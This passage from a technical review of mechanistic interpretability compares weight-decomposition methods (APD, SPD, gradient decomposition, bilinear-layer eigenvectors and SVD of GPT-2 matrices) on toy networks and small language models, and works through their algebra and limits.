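These scores alone don't prove separation, because they compare each column of $W$ only with the same column of a component. A single component equal to the whole of $W$ would also score 1 on both. SPD's rank limit nearly rules this out, because all columns of a rank-one component are parallel. APD's components have no such limit, and the evidence that APD separated the concepts comes from plots of the individual components, where each component shows one column.

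APD still had trouble with the smaller network. Braun and colleagues describe training there as very brittle, and they had to compute the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere. They suspect that the strong overlap between five directions in a plane made training brittle and the components about 10 per cent too short. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result from different random starts. In the run on this network shown in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, SPD began with 20 components, and the 15 unneeded ones shrank to almost nothing.

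The versions with an identity matrix insert it between $W$ and $W^\top$. APD failed on them, while SPD split the two-dimensional identity into two components, as described earlier. A split into five, one for each concept, would be worse by SPD's own criterion. With directions $d_c$ of length one forming a pentagon, the symmetric way to write the identity is

$$I = 0.4\sum_{c=1}^{5} d_cd_c^\top .$$

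When only concept 1 is present, its component returns 40 per cent of the input and the other four supply the rest. Every input would need all five components, although two are enough to make up the whole matrix.

### Networks with more functions than neurons

A harder test has 100 inputs, each nonzero 1 per cent of the time with a value between $-1$ and 1. A network with only 50 neurons has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs to nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carries the resulting vector past the neurons and adds it to their output. The trained network uses several neurons for each input and achieves a lower error than the obvious solution, which gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50.

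Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some stop being used during training. For each of the 100 functions, APD found a component that relied on the same neurons as the original network. To check that the components were separate, they removed half of them at a time. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, and it changed a lot otherwise.

Some components, however, also held part of a second function, and adjusting $k$ could not fully fix this. On average, one input is active at a time. With the chosen value, $k=1.28$, APD spread some functions over several components. With $k=1$, it spread fewer functions, but more components held two complete functions. In tests on a two-layer version of the network, forcing components to have rank one in each layer largely solved both problems. SPD later adopted this limit everywhere.

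SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 components, one for each function. It split their output matrix into 50 components that are always used together, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* interprets as a single mechanism. This difference makes sense because the input matrix reads from nearly perpendicular directions, so each component can respond to its own input and only slightly to the others. The output matrix reads patterns of activity across 50 neurons, and 100 such patterns cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

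SPD's result depends on $\beta_3$, the weight of the importance penalty. If $\beta_3$ is too low, a single input activates many components of the input matrix. If it is too high, SPD splits the output matrix into roughly one component per function, much as APD did, but the importances fall far below 1 and the reduced network no longer reproduces the output.

Both papers also spread the 50 neurons over two layers. APD still found components that covered both layers and held a single function, but more components held two functions than in the one-layer network. SPD found components for each function in both layers, although their contributions were slightly too large for unexplained reasons. It also handled a network with 51 neurons in three layers and 102 functions, whereas APD struggled beyond two layers. The results for these deeper networks varied with the random starting point. Because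 SPD splits each matrix separately, someone still has to decide which components in different layers belong together, which is easy only when the answer is already known.

APD did worst on a network whose weights Braun and colleagues wrote by hand instead of training. The network approximates four trigonometric curves, each with ten neurons of its own and a switch that turns it on. Small changes in APD's settings led to very different results, even though the curves share no neurons, which should make this an easy case. Braun and colleagues call the decomposition they show "cherry-picked", and even in that one, some weights ended up in the wrong component.

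### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying sparsely active circuits through local loss landscape decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, they define a loss between the network's output and a baseline output and compute its gradient with respect to the weights. They then look for low-rank directions that reconstruct these gradients with sparse coefficients.

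A single linear layer shows why this can work. Take $y = Wx$, a baseline output of zero and the loss $\tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $yx^\top$, which has rank one. If the input contains only concept $i$ at strength 1, the gradient is $w_ie_i^\top$, exactly the component that APD and SPD have to search for. If it contains concepts 1 and 2, the gradient is

$$(w_1+w_2)(e_1+e_2)^\top = w_1e_1^\top + w_2e_2^\top + w_1e_2^\top + w_2e_1^\top ,$$

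and the last two terms belong to neither concept. So in this example too, separation depends on the concepts mostly occurring apart.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, so it would miss that one component's contribution of $-3$ keeps the neuron inactive. SPD instead directly tests the effect of removing components. Directions that reconstruct the gradients also don't have to sum to the weights, so they may omit part of the network's computation.

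### Interference weights

Even when a decomposition has found the right directions, the connections between them can be misleading. Olah, Turner and Conerly studied this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). An interference weight is a connection between two concepts that exists only because their directions overlap.

In the pentagon network it is possible to list all of them. If the columns of $W$ have length one, the matrix $W^\top W$, which connects the five inputs to the five outputs, has 25 entries. The five on the diagonal are 1, and they do what the network was trained to do. Ten others are 0.31 and the remaining ten are $-0.81$. When only concept 1 is present, the outputs before the cut-off are therefore

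$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31).$$

A bias of $-0.31$ followed by ReLU sets every output except the first to zero, so the interference does no harm on this input. But someone reading the connections off the weights would find four times as many interference weights as real ones.

Discarding the small weights works here only because the concepts are equally strong. If one column had length 0.5, the real weight for that concept would be $0.5^2 = 0.25$, smaller in magnitude than every interference weight among the other four concepts. Olah and colleagues found the same problem in a language model.

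Selecting components separately for each input can avoid the problem. The toy network uses $W$ twice, so keeping only the component $w_1e_1^\top$ leaves a single connection, from input 1 to output 1. Braun and colleagues point out that APD filters out interference through its attributions, whereas methods that model a layer with sparse dictionaries use a nonlinear threshold. The filtering is imperfect, however. They suspect that APD's components came out too short because each had learned a little of the others to reproduce the interference in the original outputs. The recovery scores compare only columns of $W$, so they do not measure how well a method distinguishes real connections from interference weights.

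### Whether these networks compute in superposition

Elhage and colleagues argued that networks can both store many concepts in a few dimensions and compute more nonlinear functions than they have neurons. To show this, they trained a small network to output absolute values, which need the nonlinearity because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons looked like another example, but Braun and colleagues called it "compressed computation" because they suspected that its solution depended less on inputs being rare than superposition should.

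Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the network's advantage to a side effect of its design. Let $W_E$ be the random matrix that spreads the inputs over 1,000 dimensions. The residual connection contributes $W_E^\top W_E\,x$ to the output. The target is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the neurons have to supply

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E .$$

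If the embedding directions were exactly perpendicular, $M$ would be zero. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, its off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.03 in size, so every target contains small amounts of all the other inputs.

They then trained networks directly on targets with different matrices $M$. An unserved function has an expected squared error of $\tfrac12\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \tfrac16$ when its input is active, so serving half the functions perfectly gives an average of 0.083. With $M=0$ and rare inputs, the trained network did no better than this. It did better with random matrices, and the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without mixing, so the mixing did more than help training find a better solution.

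The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional space where $M$ has positive eigenvalues, which suggests an explanation. Without mixing, the linear part of the target is equally strong in all 100 directions, and 50 neurons can capture only half of it. Mixing strengthens some directions and weakens others, so the network can leave out the weak ones with less error. Bhagat and colleagues do not claim to have worked out the full mechanism. Weights they built by hand from $M$ alone beat the 0.083 baseline over a range of mixing strengths but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

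Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both the original paper and the critique, then joined Francisco Ferreira da Silva to look for a version of the network that does compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), they removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. One error of 0.5 and 25 errors of 0.1 both give a total squared error of 0.25, but the fourth powers add up to 0.0625 for the single large error and only 0.0025 for the small ones. The fourth power therefore favours computing all functions slightly wrongly over ignoring half of them.

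When trained on squared error, their network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well, with a loss 28 times lower than that of the solution that learns only half. Every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 had a similar effect.

The network assigns each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron takes part in 10 to 12 codes. The output matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which is the linear map that comes closest to undoing it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activity onto the neurons of a second input's code, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested. Given the codes, three numbers reproduce most of the trained network's performance, with a loss 1.13 times as high: one weight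 for neurons in the code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output.

This is good evidence for shared computation in one small network. Shi and colleagues add that the network's outputs are too weak, with a slope of about 0.81 instead of the target's 1. They also point out that it has only one layer, so it doesn't show how errors would build up over several. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts that the network computes in superposition and says the dispute is about how a trained network reads out its results.

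The new network is a better test of weight decomposition than the old one, because a split by neurons would give components that each serve 10 to 12 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they will try APD and SPD on the new network.

### What planted mechanisms leave untested

In all of the recovery tests on input matrices, the data nearly determine the answer. The inputs are rare, and each has its own coordinate or its own nearly perpendicular direction. When only concept $i$ is present, the output of $W$ is a multiple of column $i$, whatever numbers the matrix contains. Splitting the matrix into columns therefore minimises the number of components needed for almost any matrix, and an untrained matrix of random numbers should split the same way. Recovering 5, 40 or 100 columns shows that a method can solve its own optimisation problem, which is useful to know because APD often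 failed to. It is much weaker evidence that the components reflect something the network learned. The same would apply to the input matrix of the fourth-power network.

The output matrix of the 50-neuron network is a more demanding case, but the right answer was not known in advance. Braun and colleagues assumed one component per function. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports initial uncertainty and settles on a single mechanism of rank 50, a choice made after the decomposition was run and with some support from theoretical work that was then unpublished. The geometric argument about overlapping patterns makes a single mechanism more plausible. But because the decomposition influenced the choice of answer, its agreement with that answer is only weak evidence that the method works.

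The settings also depended on knowledge of the data. APD's $k$ was based on the known frequency of the inputs. SPD had exactly 100 components for each matrix of the one-layer network, so it could not have split the input matrix into more than the expected number. It could have used all 100 on the output matrix, so the 50 it found there are more informative. When $\beta_3$ is too low and one concept activates many components, the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows that the input contains a single concept. In a language model, the same result might be mistaken for a discovery of finer concepts.

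The concepts in the toy data also occur independently, whereas concepts in real data can be correlated, as cows and grass might be in photographs. Nor is any toy concept a special case of another. The tests therefore don't show how the methods handle correlated or nested concepts, including whether they merge them.

Both methods assume that a network's mechanisms sum to its weights and that removing the idle ones doesn't affect the output. Braun and colleagues found this approximately true in their toy networks and leave it as an empirical question for other networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposes bringing planted mechanisms closer to real networks by inserting an identity matrix into a trained language model and checking whether the decomposition returns it as one high-rank piece. A failure would reveal a problem with the method or its settings, but a success would show only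 that the method works on the inserted matrix, whose purpose was already known.

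## Eigenvectors of bilinear layers in image and language models

Networks trained on real images or text have no planted mechanisms to check a decomposition against, so researchers have to judge it in other ways, such as looking at the patterns it finds, reading the text that activates a component, or deleting components and counting the errors. Bilinear layers are a convenient place to start because an orthogonal decomposition of such a layer is exact and needs only the weights. Pearce and colleagues introduced one in *Weight-based Decomposition* and developed it further in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (ICLR 2025). Many of the components it finds look sensible, but some mix concepts in ways that one can work out by hand.

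### From an output to its eigenvectors

The method starts with a choice of output direction $o$. The eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of its interaction matrix $Q$ turn the output into a sum of squares:

$$o^\top g(x) = x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2 .$$

Each term depends on a single eigenvector, so the contributions add up. A term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. Keeping the $k$ terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest rank-$k$ approximation to $Q$.

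In a digit classifier, the natural output directions are the ten that produce the digit scores. An embedding matrix $E$ first maps the pixels into the layer's input space, so an eigenvector $v$ responds to the pixel pattern $E^\top v$, which one can display as an image. Although the eigenvectors are perpendicular in the embedding space, their pixel patterns generally are not.

As with any two successive linear maps, an invertible matrix $M$ can also change the embedding $E$ without changing the network's function, as long as the layer undoes the change. If $M$ is a rotation, the pixel patterns stay the same, but other choices of $M$ can alter them. A network's function therefore doesn't determine its eigenvectors, and only experiments can show whether separately trained networks learn the same ones.

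### Handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. In a model with 300 dimensions, they kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, counting those with positive and negative eigenvalues together, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some of the top eigenvectors resemble a whole digit, and others match part of one.

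Pearce and colleagues found that the first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 both detect the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and that the next two detect the bottom of the digit. If the concept is "has a top stroke", it occupies at least two components. This overlap grew when they trained on images shifted by up to seven pixels. More eigenvectors were then important, and several had similar patterns at different locations.

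A single eigenvector can also give a misleading account of how the network recognises a digit. The three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so Pearce and colleagues expect the two contributions to cancel on 4s.

The eigenvectors recur across training runs. Pearce and colleagues compared the top eigenvector for each digit between models of the same size from different runs and found average cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, which were higher for larger models. The top eigenvectors of a 300-dimensional model also had counterparts in a 30-dimensional one, with cosine similarities of 0.5 to 0.6, and many of these pairs looked alike.

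This is evidence that training settles on particular eigenvectors, even though the function alone does not determine them, but it is much weaker evidence that each eigenvector is a single concept. If the algebra forces two concepts into the same eigenvector, every training run that learns those concepts will produce the same mixture.

### Two patterns in one eigenvector

The second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 contains two versions of the digit, one at each of two slants, with opposite signs. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular patterns for the two slants, each of length one, and let $v = (a-b)/\sqrt2$. Then

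$$(v^\top x)^2 = \tfrac12\,(a^\top x - b^\top x)^2 .$$

An image that matches only $a$ or only $b$, with strength 3, gives 4.5. An image that matches both equally gives zero. So the eigenvector works like an "exclusive or", and it can respond to both slants because a handwritten 1 has only one of them.

Ordinary rank-one components can also hold two concepts with opposite signs, but they keep the sign in their output, so a later cut-off at zero can separate the two. Here the square removes the sign within the layer. Pearce and colleagues count the eigenvector as polysemantic, but one could also argue that the network uses a single concept, "a 1 at either slant", since this term raises the same score by the same amount for both slants.

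In another case, the right answer is clear because the task treats two patterns alike. Stephen Casper had posed a puzzle in which a classifier must answer "true" if an image resembles a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with dark and light exchanged. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector is positive where the target is bright and negative elsewhere, so the square of its dot product with the image is large for both the target and its negative. A few eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit accidents of the training images, and they disappeared under stronger regularisation (measures during training that discourage overfitting).

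An eigenvector can contain two patterns, distinguished by sign, but more than two concepts can share one if they never occur together. *Weight-based Decomposition* gives a thought experiment in which every image contains a small digit in just one of its four quadrants. A single eigenvector would then probably contain patterns for all four quadrants.

The algebra makes this plausible. Let $p_1,\dots,p_4$ be perpendicular directions of length one that detect the same stroke in each quadrant, and compare two interaction matrices:

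$$Q_{\text{merged}} = \Big(\sum_k p_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_k\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad Q_{\text{separate}} = \sum_k p_kp_k^\top .$$

On an image with a digit only in quadrant 1, the merged and separate matrices both give $(p_1^\top x)^2$. They differ only in products between quadrants, which are always zero in these data. The merged matrix has one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and it is an equal mixture of all four patterns. The separate matrix has four eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, so any rotation of them is equally valid, including one that contains the same equal mixture. The eigenvectors may therefore combine the quadrants even if the network processes them separately.

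### Noise and weight decay

The training method affects how readable the eigenvectors are. Without regularisation, many of them have large values near the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely bright, which suggests that the network has fitted a few unusual training images. Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the input of every layer, with a third of the input's standard deviation. This removed the large edge values and raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, removed fine-grained noise from the eigenvectors but reduced accuracy. Using both methods together gave about the same accuracy as using neither.

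*Bilinear MLPs* reports that weight decay leaves fewer eigenvalues of noticeable size but barely changes the eigenvectors, while input noise makes the eigenvectors cleaner. The paper contradicts itself on rank. According to the main text, noise produces a lower-rank spectrum, but in the appendix's measurements, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay decreases it.

The quadrant example supports the appendix. A neuron in a bilinear layer has two reading directions and a writing direction, and its strength is the product of their three lengths. The squared lengths of a neuron of strength $s$ must add up to at least $3s^{2/3}$. The merged version needs one neuron of strength 4, for a minimum total of about 7.6, while the separate version needs four neurons of strength 1, for a minimum total of 12. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours the merged version.

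Noise has the opposite effect. The merged version multiplies the signal in the occupied quadrant by the noise in the three empty ones, so the noise in its output has twice the standard deviation of that in the separate version. If real digits behave similarly, weight decay shortens the list of eigenvectors partly by putting more concepts into each. These calculations cover only the thought experiment, and neither paper tests whether noise or weight decay changes how many concepts an eigenvector holds.

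### Words and dictionary directions as outputs

*Weight-based Decomposition* also examines a one-layer language model with 22 million parameters, trained on the simple children's stories in TinyStories. It analyzes the model's output score for the word "swim". The eigenvectors for this score at first reflected grammar that would suit almost any verb, so Pearce and colleagues subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb".

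Most of the resulting eigenvectors seemed to have one meaning. For example, one positive eigenvector responds to aquatic animals as the subject of the sentence, and one negative eigenvector responds to water in which people don't usually swim, such as rain, puddles and baths. But the top positive eigenvector responds to both the phrase "love to" and descriptions of putting on clothes, where "swim" is the beginning of "swimsuit". Both contexts usually occur in stories about a pool or the sea.

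Some of this mixing comes from the choice of output. The network has to raise the score of the same word fragment whether a verb or a piece of clothing follows, so an analysis that starts from that score combines both cases. A more specific output direction might separate them.

In deeper models, most layers do not write directly to word scores. Pearce and colleagues therefore took output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on a layer's output. They tested this about two thirds of the way through three language models, which had 6, 12 and 16 layers and up to 335 million parameters. For each direction, they compared the autoencoder's activation with an approximation that used only the top few eigenvectors.

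The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most directions had a correlation above 0.75 with two. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56 per cent of the variance, which is a lot for two of several hundred eigenvectors. However, the comparison includes only inputs on which the autoencoder's direction is active, so it leaves out errors on other inputs, where the true response is zero but the two eigenvectors may predict a strong one. Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower for inactive directions and attribute this to noise.

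The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, they trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The usual measure of an autoencoder's quality barely improved, while the correlation more than tripled. The language model's weights did not change, so the low rank depends partly on which output directions are chosen. The paper's main example also shows that low rank does not mean each eigenvector represents a single concept.

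### The negation circuit

In the fourth layer of the six-layer model, Pearce and colleagues found two output directions that are active on words such as "not" and "never". One raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other raises the scores of negative words such as "bad" and "sad". The paper calls them "not-good" and "not-bad". They point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of $-0.975$, so a single axis represents both, with opposite signs.

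The not-good output needs two things at once: a negation, and a context that would otherwise lead the model to expect a negative word. The layer then reverses the expectation. In the interaction matrix, input directions for negation have strong interactions with those for sentiment, but neither group interacts much with itself. (The paper describes the main group of sentiment inputs as favouring negative words in one paragraph and positive words in the next, but the algebra is the same either way.)

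Let $n$ be the input direction for negation and $s$ the one for the relevant sentiment, perpendicular and of length one. An output that depends only on their product, with strength $c$, has the interaction matrix

$$Q = \tfrac{c}{2}\,(ns^\top + sn^\top).$$

Multiplying it by $n$ gives $\tfrac c2 s$, and multiplying it by $s$ gives $\tfrac c2 n$. It follows that

$$Q(n+s) = \tfrac c2\,(n+s), \qquad Q(n-s) = -\tfrac c2\,(n-s).$$

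The eigenvectors are therefore $v_+ = (n+s)/\sqrt2$ and $v_- = (n-s)/\sqrt2$, with equal and opposite eigenvalues. Each contains both concepts in equal amounts, no matter how distinct the concepts are in the network. Better training would not change this, because the mixing follows from the requirement that no eigenvector interact with another.

The eigenvalue spectrum of the not-good output has two outliers, 0.62 and $-0.66$, very close to this prediction. The table uses these values with the idealised directions:

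| Input | Term for $v_+$ | Term for $v_-$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation alone, $n$ | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Sentiment alone, $s$ | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Both, $n+s$ | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation with the opposite sentiment, $n-s$ | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

When the input contains only a negation, both eigenvectors respond, but the output is almost zero. Removing $v_-$ would leave an output of 0.31 there, a false alarm. Both eigenvectors are needed whenever either concept is present. Studied one at a time, each would look like a vague detector of "negation or sentiment".

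Taken together, however, the two eigenvectors determine both concepts. For eigenvalues of opposite sign, the output is a difference of two squares, which factorises:

$$\lambda_+(v_+^\top x)^2 - |\lambda_-|(v_-^\top x)^2 = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_+}\,v_+^\top x + \sqrt{|\lambda_-|}\,v_-^\top x\big)\big(\sqrt{\lambda_+}\,v_+^\top x - \sqrt{|\lambda_-|}\,v_-^\top x\big).$$

The two factors read along $n$ and $s$, up to scale, and these directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of $-0.03$ for the reported eigenvalues. A pair of large eigenvalues with opposite signs therefore suggests that the output is a product of two concepts, and that one should factorise the pair before interpreting it. The method does not work for two eigenvalues of the same sign, since a sum of two squares has no such factorisation.

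Pearce and colleagues already had candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's input, so they did not need this step. They projected these concepts onto the two eigenvectors and found negation and sentiment in separate clusters. The sentiment cluster matched the difference between the output directions for "bad" and "good", and the negation cluster matched the layer's input for the word "not" on its own.

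The two eigenvectors describe the real circuit only approximately. On inputs where the not-good output is active, they predict its strength with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations, so other eigenvectors clearly contribute. Pearce and colleagues also state that they cherry-picked the circuit, so this example shows that the method can find such circuits but not how often it does.

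### Eigenvectors of different outputs

The eigenvectors for one output are perpendicular to each other, but they need not be perpendicular to those for another output. If a second output depends on negation together with a third concept $t$, perpendicular to both $n$ and $s$, its eigenvectors are $(n+t)/\sqrt2$ and $(n-t)/\sqrt2$, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the first pair. Negation then appears in all four eigenvectors, but none of them contains only negation. The plane of the first pair meets the plane of the second only along $n$, so comparing two outputs, as with joint diagonalisation, can reveal a concept that neither reveals alone.

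The overlap caused Pearce and colleagues a practical problem when they built adversarial masks, patterns that make the classifier misread an image when one adds them to it. A mask along one digit's eigenvector would also activate eigenvectors for other digits. They solved this with the pseudoinverse, which for a set of linearly independent eigenvectors supplies one mask $m_i$ for each, such that

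$$v_j^\top m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i=j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$, the pattern $v_1$ has a product of 0.6 with $v_2$, whereas the mask $m_1=(1,-0.75)$ has a product of 1 with $v_1$ and 0 with $v_2$. However, the mask no longer looks like the eigenvector, so a mask made from an eigenvector that clearly resembles a 3 does not look like a 3.

Masks from the top three eigenvectors reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they pushed the classifier's answers towards the intended digit. Constructing the masks required no training and no runs of the network, so the result is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the classifier's decisions. The experiment does not test whether each eigenvector has a single meaning, because a mask from an eigenvector that mixes two concepts would also work.

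The pseudoinverse has a second use, in rebuilding the whole tensor from the interaction matrices of many outputs. If two output directions nearly coincide, their interaction matrices contain much of the same information, and a simple sum would count it twice. Pearce and colleagues therefore write

$$T = \sum_k o_k^{+}\otimes Q_k ,$$

where the directions $o_k^{+}$ come from the pseudoinverse of the output directions and correct for their overlap. Splitting every $Q_k$ into eigenvectors then gives an exact decomposition of the layer. It is also very large. With the 2,048 autoencoder directions of the six-layer model and 512 eigenvectors for each, it has about a million terms, while the layer itself has only 2,048 neurons.

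### Deeper networks

Applying the method layer by layer makes the number of eigenvectors grow even faster. Each eigenvector of the last layer serves as an output direction for the layer before it, so a two-layer classifier with 300 dimensions has 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. Pearce and colleagues consider the layer-by-layer approach useful for small networks but doubt that it will scale.

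*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* avoids the growth by choosing one set of perpendicular directions between each pair of layers, based on how the whole network uses them. In a three-layer classifier of photographed house numbers, about 70 per cent of the dimensions could be removed without loss of accuracy. Separate SVDs of each layer had suggested an effective number of dimensions between 83 and 229 out of 256, while the joint method suggested between 2 and 13. Much of what a layer can compute therefore has little effect on the whole network. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the eigenvector analysis to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Both extensions keep the components perpendicular, so mixtures such as $n+s$ and $n-s$ remain possible.

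### Dropping orthogonality

Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to limit the usefulness of eigenvectors most when many eigenvalues are large. They therefore propose applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself, though this is untested.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, take up part of this idea, following the earlier *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). Their dictionary describes a model's activations, however, and not the weight tensor of one of its layers. For each activation vector $x$, the autoencoder reconstructs $xx^\top$, the table of all products of pairs of activations. In the simplest version, entry $i$ of the dictionary has the activation

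$$z_i = (w_i^\top x)^2 ,$$

the same form as for an eigenvector, but the directions $w_i$ need not be perpendicular. A second version lets each entry combine several such squares, with a penalty or limit that keeps the combinations sparse. A third removes this restriction.

In the 0.8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5, the sparse combinations reconstructed the activations better than single squares did, and the unrestricted version did better still. Dooms and colleagues take this as a sign that many concepts occupy several dimensions. Most of the sparse combinations needed five dimensions or fewer.

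Even with orthogonality relaxed, some entries are not monosemantic. One entry is positive for "for" in "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for". Another separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. Others contain several overlapping directions. Each of these may be a distinction that the model uses as a unit, but Dooms and colleagues have not yet removed entries to see how the model's output changes.

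The dictionaries also vary with the strength of the sparsity penalty. When two autoencoders differed only in this penalty, their individual entries agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, although the overall spaces they captured agreed by more than 90 per cent at similar levels of sparsity. Similarly, an SVD with nearly tied singular values identifies a space reliably but not the directions within it. Dooms and colleagues suggest that it may be better to ask which decomposition is easiest to interpret than which is the true one. That is reasonable for describing activations, but it means no longer claiming that a particular entry is a unit of the network's own computation.

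Some questions can be answered without choosing components. One comparison in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* used a house-number classifier trained to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on ordinary images barely showed the effect of this training, but comparing the weight tensors revealed it without any diamond images, most clearly in the part of the tensor for the digit 9. This locates a change in one output but does not identify the concept behind it.

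All of these weight-based methods need layers that multiply their inputs without further nonlinearity, which excludes most current language models. Pearce and colleagues tried to convert one, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Its layers also multiply the outputs of two linear maps, but first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. They gradually made that function linear and trained the model on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. Its final prediction loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way without the conversion. *Weight-based Decomposition* cautions that such a conversion may change a model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, so the eigenvectors of the converted model may not describe the original.

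## Singular vectors of pretrained transformers

The SVD applies to any weight matrix, unlike the eigenvector method for bilinear layers. Researchers have used it on ordinary pretrained transformers, mostly GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019 that is small by current standards.

A transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, for each token of the text. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because every layer writes into the space that the unembedding matrix reads, one can multiply a component's writing direction by that matrix to see which tokens' scores the component raises.

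### Labels from the vocabulary

In 2022, two researchers computed the SVD of each weight matrix in GPT-2, multiplied the singular vectors on the residual-stream side by the unembedding matrix, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. The lists often had an obvious theme, while lists from matrices of random numbers had none. In one late attention head of GPT-2 Medium, for example, one component gave high scores to words about newspapers and another to words about social media.

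They gave examples for attention heads but no count. They inspected 960 components of the MLP input matrices by hand, 40 in each of 24 layers, and accepted a component if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. They accepted a larger share in deeper layers. They then had the language model GPT-3 propose themes for the first 30 components of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check the proposals. About 70 to 80 per cent of the components passed, often with 40 to 50 per cent in early layers and 80 to 90 per cent in late ones. GPT-3 tended to invent themes, which the second prompt only partly corrected. The weaker components looked less interpretable when inspected by hand, but the automatic labels showed no such decline.

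An intervention supported at least one label. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing a component labelled "fire" lowered that word's score much more than removing other components of the same head did. Removing the head's "ice" component raised the score. But removing a single component rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

The hand count excluded lists that mixed several themes, so it could reveal some polysemantic components, but it would miss many others. Suppose a writing direction is $0.9\,a + 0.44\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions of length one for words about fire and words about law. The fire words score about twice as high, so the top of the list may contain nothing else, although law accounts for about a fifth of the direction's squared length. A concept that the model never expresses as a word would not appear at all. That may be why most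 components in the first few layers had no theme, since early layers largely produce input for later layers.

A vocabulary label also describes only what a component writes, not when it is active. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) describe a component in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose top tokens are "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". Its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of any other pronoun component they list. Its average reading is 0.755 on prompts about a man and 0.774 on prompts about a woman, so it hardly distinguishes the two, even though its tokens alone would suggest that it detects feminine contexts.

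### Crowded matrices and near-ties

Readers of the 2022 work objected that if a model uses 10,000 sparse directions in 768 dimensions, the SVD of a matrix can return at most 768 of them, and only if they are perpendicular. This argument implies that attention matrices should be easier to interpret than MLP matrices, because they have lower rank and each probably handles fewer concepts. The observations only partly fit this prediction. MLP matrices did cover more unrelated topics than attention heads, but their individual components kept recognisable themes further down the spectrum.

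The other objection was that close singular values leave the singular vectors poorly determined. On a logarithmic scale, the nonzero singular values of an attention matrix decline roughly exponentially up to the 64th, with a steeper drop over the first few. An early plot had seemed to show that nearly all of them were about equal.

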